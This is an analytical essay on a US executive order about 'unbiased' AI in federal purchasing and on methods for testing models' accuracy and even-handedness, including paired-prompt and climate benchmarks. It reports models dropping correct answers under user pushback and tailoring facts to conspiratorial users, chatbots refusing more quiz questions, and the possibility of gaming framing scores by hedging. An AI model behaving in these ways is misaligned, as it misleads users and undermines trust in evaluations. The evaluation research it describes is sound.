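The order also does not define "ideological", set a test of truthfulness, or name a person or body to decide what is true. Each agency head must put the principles into contracts for language models, so in practice the agency buying the model decides. If a vendor breaks the principles and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

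This arrangement causes trouble when officials regard expert opinion as ideological. The order's description of DEI covers "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", which is a complaint about accuracy, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Economists have tested for discrimination by sending employers matched job applications under different names and counting the replies. A truthful model asked about hiring would report their findings, including evidence of racial bias. An official who considers systemic racism a dogma could say that this answer violates the neutrality principle.

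The conflict can arise in medicine too, where a developer might train its model to rely on the consensus of vaccine researchers. Someone who believes that drug companies control those researchers would see that choice as political. The clause on uncertainty doesn't resolve the dispute, because the critic could cite the CDC's current page as proof that "reliable information" is contradictory. A developer could reply that a source's reliability depends on its evidence and methods, whoever publishes it. That is the better reading, but the order doesn't require an agency head to accept it.

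### Do the government's rules politicise facts?

Critics of the order say that if the government buys AI only from developers it considers unbiased, it will reward answers it likes. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned against the government acting as a "Ministry of AI Truth". Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to technology companies that the policy gave them a financial reason to avoid answers that would upset the administration. Brookings says the White House is pressing companies towards conservative beliefs "under the guise of neutrality".

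Some of the critics' evidence comes from the AI Action Plan, which the White House released on the same day as the order. The plan directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". This instruction does not require any model to deny that humans are warming the planet. Still, an administration mainly concerned with accuracy would have little reason to remove references to misinformation. The wording gives critics good grounds for suspicion, though it doesn't prove that agencies will punish a correct answer about climate.

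Defenders of the order can point to its text. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation of technology, argued that nothing in it requires or forbids particular outputs. The order covers only federal purchasing, and it says the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. It tells the White House budget office to write guidance that is not too prescriptive and gives vendors latitude. Vendors can meet the order's requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing a system prompt, specification or test results. On that reading, a developer that openly tells its model to follow the scientific evidence has little to fear, even from an official who dislikes that instruction.

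Disclosure works less well if companies can stop publishing whenever they choose. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a critique of the February 2025 version, objected that a company like OpenAI could start keeping its real specification secret the following year without breaking any commitment. The reader also wanted companies to publish the rules for models they use only internally.

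The limit to federal purchasing also offers less protection than it seems to. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a company has reason to sell the same one to agencies and the public. A vendor that adjusted its model to satisfy one department might change the answers everyone else receives. Brookings offers some evidence on whether vendors have done this.

Its researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025. Five of the chatbots were mainstream (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama), and two came from conservative platforms. The first quiz, the Political Compass Test, has 62 questions and measures economic and social views. The second, from the Pew Research Center, has 16 questions and places people on a single scale from left to right. The researchers asked each question three times in fresh conversations, used the most frequent answer, and compared the results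 with those from a 2024 study by David Rozado.

Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had moved noticeably to the right, but that result depended on the quiz. Pew's quiz placed it on the left, as an "establishment liberal". The others still leaned left when they answered. Gemini kept refusing to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version.

The two conservative products show how hard it is to change a chatbot's politics reliably. Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question, but its answers to 42.5% of the questions differed between attempts. Truth Social's Truth Search cited a few conservative outlets but still scored on the left in both quizzes.

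These results are evidence against the fear that the whole industry quickly shifted to please the US government. They reveal little about how chatbots handle settled facts, because most quiz questions ask for opinions, and a chatbot could give the same opinions while becoming vaguer about vaccines. The researchers also ran their tests before the order's purchasing rules had taken full effect. The budget office issued its guidance, memorandum M-26-04, only in December 2025.

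The order's two principles were still in place in December 2026, and no agency was publicly known to have cancelled a contract over either of them. In the government's best-known clash with a developer, Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company "woke". That dispute was over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, not the accuracy of its answers, but it showed that the administration was willing to use its buying power against a developer without relying on the order.

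### Applying the rules to "Do vaccines cause autism?"

Suppose a model answers: "No. Large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Researchers have studied some other infant vaccines less, but there is no good evidence that those cause autism either. The CDC's website has disputed the general statement that vaccines don't cause autism since November 2025, without new evidence of a link."

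All four sets of rules permit that answer and, on their most natural reading, favour it. None calls for giving the supposed link equal time. OpenAI's rule for factual questions calls for the position with the strongest scientific support, and Anthropic's calls for plain speech where the evidence is clear. xAI's rules call for scepticism but still require the model to defer to well-substantiated claims. The executive order requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge real gaps, as the answer does in its sentence about other vaccines.

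These instructions give models more freedom in the rest of the reply. Under OpenAI's acceptance standard, a model could spend several sentences on why many parents suspect vaccines. Under Anthropic's rule, the suspicion being common would not be a reason to do so. If the user replied "No, they do cause autism", OpenAI's model could restate the consensus and not argue further. An xAI model told to distrust mainstream authority might open with the CDC's doubts or dismiss them, depending on which authority it treated as mainstream.

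The order leaves the most room for interpretation, because its meaning depends on the agency that applies it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. heads the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, so he would be the agency head for any model the department buys. He could argue that a flat "no" conceals uncertainty and so breaches the truth-seeking principle. The vendor could cite the Danish MMR study in response, but under the contract Kennedy's department would still be the first to decide whether the vendor had complied.

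## How to test whether a model's answers follow the evidence

A federal agency that suspects a model's answers are untruthful or ideological needs evidence before it can end the contract. Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), lists what agencies can ask vendors to provide, most of which is documents.

### What a federal buyer can ask for

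Agencies must request four things from every vendor of a language model: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the Unbiased AI Principles. If the planned use calls for more information, an agency may also ask about system prompts, content filters and any training that affects factual accuracy. It may also request accuracy benchmark scores and the results of bias evaluations. Vought's example of a bias evaluation is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics".

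Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report offending answers. Contracts should identify the key requirements as material, which makes the contracts easier to terminate for default. National security systems are exempt, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable".

The memorandum doesn't specify how accurate a model must be, which questions an agency should ask it, or whose answers count as correct. A vendor could supply all four required items without ever testing its model on vaccines.

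Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects that vendors evaluate their own systems. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), she points out that an earlier budget-office memorandum required independent evaluation of AI systems, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it. Companies can also tune a model to do well on a popular benchmark. Complaints usually go to the vendor, which then decides whether to act on them.

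Hickok's objection to self-evaluation is strong, because the vendor chooses the tests and stands to lose a contract if it fails them. The problem with complaints is smaller for agency staff than for the public, since staff should have their own reporting process. An agency could check language models' answers against known facts even if Hickok were right that the models have no mechanism for determining what is factual.

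### Tests of even-handedness

The memorandum's example is a paired-prompt test, which compares a model's answers to mirrored requests from opposite political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The tasks include persuasive essays, evaluations of evidence and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similarly helpful, and whether each answer refused the request or acknowledged opposing views.

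Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Llama 4 66%. Small gaps between these scores mean little, partly because Anthropic ran some models with their system prompts and others without. Anthropic also used one of its own models as the grader, but this was a smaller problem than it sounds because GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness matched that model's 92% of the time.

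OpenAI also varies the political slant of its prompts, but it grades each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question for each of 100 topics, from charged liberal wording to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
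- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (a great deal of bias). The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics, so this figure is a poor guide to its political answers.

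Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic scores accuracy separately. OpenAI's prompts include factual questions, and its definitions allow a model to correct a user or to give one side when only one is legitimate. A model should therefore lose no points for a plain answer about vaccines, but it might not lose any for a false answer either. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* lists accuracy as one of three qualities the grader considers in explanations and analysis. But the grader decides only which of two answers is better, or that they are similarly helpful, so two equally inaccurate answers can pass.

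Anthropic's prompts may include settled questions. An anonymous Hacker News commenter, in a thread copied by frontpage, reported finding in them the claims that climate change is mainly natural and that Joe Biden won the 2020 election illegitimately. Anthropic has published the prompts, so anyone can check. If the commenter is right, the scoring could penalise honesty when prompts ask what research supports each position, because an honest model will have far more to report for one than for the other, and the grader may mark the pair as uneven. Prompts that ask for essays need not cause this problem, since a model can write equally good essays for and against Biden's legitimacy, as a student might in a debating class.

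The score for opposing views has a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of its answers, the highest rate of the six models. Anthropic treats this as a sign that a model considers counterarguments, yet the top of its grading scale includes answers so hedged that their position is hard to find. The average doesn't distinguish a caveat in an essay about abortion, which is often welcome, from a caveat about whether vaccines cause autism, which may be false balance.

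*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) avoids this difficulty by testing only policy questions that involve values. It suggests that showing people both sides could still promote true beliefs if factual arguments are more persuasive than the weaker ones beside them, but leaves this for future research. Dixon and Clarke's vaccine experiment gives a reason to doubt it, since readers became less certain of the truth after reading a balanced article.

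### Why symmetry is not enough

Suppose testers collect 100 true claims, such as "the MMR vaccine does not cause autism", and write a false claim that contradicts each one. Model A accepts 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Model B answers "experts disagree" every time.

A test that rewards identical treatment of both claims in a pair would give Model B a perfect score. If Model A's errors are independent, it would treat the claims identically in only about 18 of the 100 pairs, accepting both claims in 9 and rejecting both in 9. But Model A judges 180 of the 200 claims correctly, while Model B never says which claim is true. Testers need a separate accuracy score to detect this difference.

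Real graders sometimes reward answers like Model B's. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and people had different perspectives. Claude marked those pairs as uneven.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, scores helpfulness separately from consistent framing. A model that hedges everything scores well on framing and badly on helpfulness, and a model that argues whatever the user wants gets the opposite scores. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, framing became more consistent but helpfulness fell at roughly the same rate. This suggests that a company can improve a model's framing score by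 making its answers less useful.

Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's paired prompts on newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Grok 4.3 scored 53%, whereas Anthropic had reported 96% for Grok 4 six months earlier. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap, but an agency should not rely on a score for an older version of the model it is buying.

A helpfulness score would catch Model B but not a model that gives detailed, confident and false answers. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by scoring neutrality and accuracy separately. It tested four models, with web search available, on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. AI judges applied standards written by experts in journalism, policy and intelligence.

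| Model | Answers judged neutral | Answers with no false claim | Share of claims judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 4.30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 0.85% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 3.62% |

Claude does better than GPT-5.5 on neutrality but worse on accuracy, so a buyer who looked at only one of these could choose either model depending on which it was. Longer answers are more likely to contain at least one false claim, and Claude made about 17 checkable claims per answer, compared with 14 for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 also has the lowest share of false claims, so length doesn't explain its lead in accuracy.

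The choice of judge might affect the results. The AI judge of factual claims ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so OpenAI's models helped to grade OpenAI's answers. It also tended to reject claims that human experts had accepted. The experts agreed with each other less about accuracy (0.39) than about neutrality (0.72), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement was over how strictly to read phrases such as "most states". Testers who use narrowly worded claims about settled questions should have less trouble with this.

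The *NewsBench* method for judging neutrality suits settled questions better than a simple comparison of pairs. The judge first sorts prompts into types, including factual, loaded and value-based ones, and applies different standards to each. A model should balance its answer to a value question but correct a false premise in a loaded one.

### Four kinds of failure

Two models with the same accuracy score can have different faults. A model asked about climate change might say that scientists are evenly split on its cause, which is false balance. It might drop a correct answer because the user insists that the sun is responsible, which is sycophancy. It might say that warming will certainly end civilisation by 2050, which is overstatement, or it might give the wrong date for a climate treaty, which is plain error. Developers need to know which fault a model has, because fixing one can make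 another worse. For example, training a model to add caveats may reduce overstatement but increase false balance.

The November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London measured plain error and sycophancy separately. The researchers tested up to 33 models on nine sets of climate and environmental questions, two of them written for the study. The models answered about 90% of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). Accuracy ranged from 88% to 96% depending on the test (Heath, 2026, *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*).

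Models made more errors on harder tasks. When researchers showed models a scientific claim and some evidence and asked whether the evidence supported or undermined the claim, the best models were right only 71% to 77% of the time. Global Issues reported that average scores were also lower in Urdu (81.4%) and Swahili (78.3%) than in English (88.6%). A vendor's English results may therefore overstate how well a model will perform for an agency that plans to use it in several languages.

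*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) measured sycophancy by challenging correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. It reported that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. Kitson reports that eight in ten models changed their responses, but Global Issues and Das both apply the figure to the changed answers, and every model gave way at some point. Most of the changes therefore followed mild pushback, which ordinary users often give, rather than elaborate deception.

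A model could get a perfect score on this part of the test by never changing its answers, so testers should also challenge wrong answers with good evidence and check whether the model corrects them.

Models can also adjust their answers to a user who hasn't disputed anything. In December 2025 the campaign group Global Witness published a test in which chatbots talked to two invented users, one of whom held conspiratorial beliefs. According to the AI Incident Database, one chatbot told the conspiratorial user that a question in the background of the COP climate summit was "is the sky getting warmer". The chatbot presented a settled question as open to suit the user, so sycophancy led to false balance. Meta AI gave both users very similar information about climate. Radio Free's *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies denial and disinformation* (2025) reported that ChatGPT recommended climate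 sceptics but added a warning.

A chatbot can adjust its answer to the user without misstating the facts. One told the conspiratorial user that energy efficiency can make economic sense even for someone who doubts the mainstream account of climate change. That is true, and it may persuade someone whom a lecture would not. Global Witness accepts that chatbots can personalise answers as long as they don't endorse misleading claims. It wrote the personas and judged the replies without an independent answer key, so its examples are good evidence that chatbots sometimes tailor facts to the user, but they don't show how often.

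Tests that check only for climate denial will miss exaggeration. Tamang compared models' statements about the impacts of climate change with the IPCC's assessments and found that the models overstated them. A model that put climate sensitivity at 5°C would also be overstating it, because that is well above the IPCC's likely range. A grader that checks only whether the answer attributes warming to humans might still mark it correct.

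False balance is the hardest of the four to count in a quiz, because a grader may record "experts disagree" as a wrong answer or as no answer. Testers could instead ask open questions and classify each reply by whether it gives the rejected explanation roughly equal weight, much as Boykoff and Boykoff classified newspaper stories.

### Who writes the answer key

To score accuracy, testers must first decide which answers are correct. For established climate science, they can use the IPCC's published assessments, as Tamang did. This was harder for the UNESCO and University College London team, whose 656 questions about climate policy included some on whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. The team took its correct answers from En-ROADS, a computer simulation of energy and climate policy. Models scored 33.8% on the questions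 about combined effects, barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. However, that score measures agreement with one simulation, whose assumptions are more open to dispute than the cause of recent warming.

The choice of questions can bias a test even if every answer in the key is correct. Climate denial, belief in a vaccine–autism link and the stolen-election claim are more common on the American right. A test of only such claims would not detect a model that repeats falsehoods popular on the left. In August 2026, Just Facts, a research institute that describes its outlook as conservative and libertarian, published a 100-question test that covers falsehoods from both sides. That is an improvement, but Just Facts chose both the questions and the answers, so its key deserves the same scrutiny as one from Global Witness.

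A test of 100 questions is also fairly small. If a model gets 90 right, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way, assuming the questions are a random sample of those the tester could have asked. Another model that scored 94 might not be any better. The margin accounts only for chance, not for a slanted choice of questions or a mistake in the answer key.

Wilde and colleagues tried to reduce slant by recruiting panels of experts with different professional and intellectual backgrounds. But their company, Forum AI, keeps private the full decision charts it uses for neutrality. A public answer key with a source for each answer would be easier to trust, especially if reviewers from both parties approved it before seeing how any model scored.

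### Gaps on vaccines and elections

Researchers have tested chatbots on climate change much more than on vaccines or election results. Cheon's study tested small models for false balance on vaccines, but those models may not behave like the products most people use.

Most election tests from 2025 and 2026 don't measure whether models report election results accurately. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes a 600-prompt test of whether Claude follows the company's usage policy. *Polistemics* (2026) tests models on German and Dutch politics. The models treated the German parties about equally when they had good information, scoring 94% to 99% for each. The gaps grew when the information was missing or inconclusive. In one condition, Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the other parties. Most of the gaps came from unfaithful summaries and misplaced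 confidence rather than language that favored a party, so a test of tone alone would have missed them.

In early 2024, Proof News had election officials and other experts rate answers from five models, and they judged about half inaccurate. Most of the questions were about how to vote, and developers have since replaced all five models. It is hard to find a recent test that asks leading chatbots who won the 2020 US election and then disputes the answer, as the UNESCO and University College London team did with climate.

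An agency could fill some of these gaps itself. Before buying a chatbot for a public health helpline, it could write narrow questions about vaccines, add mirrored false claims, and have staff dispute both the chatbot's right answers and its wrong ones. M-26-04 doesn't forbid this, though the answer key might be wrong if Kennedy's health department wrote it.
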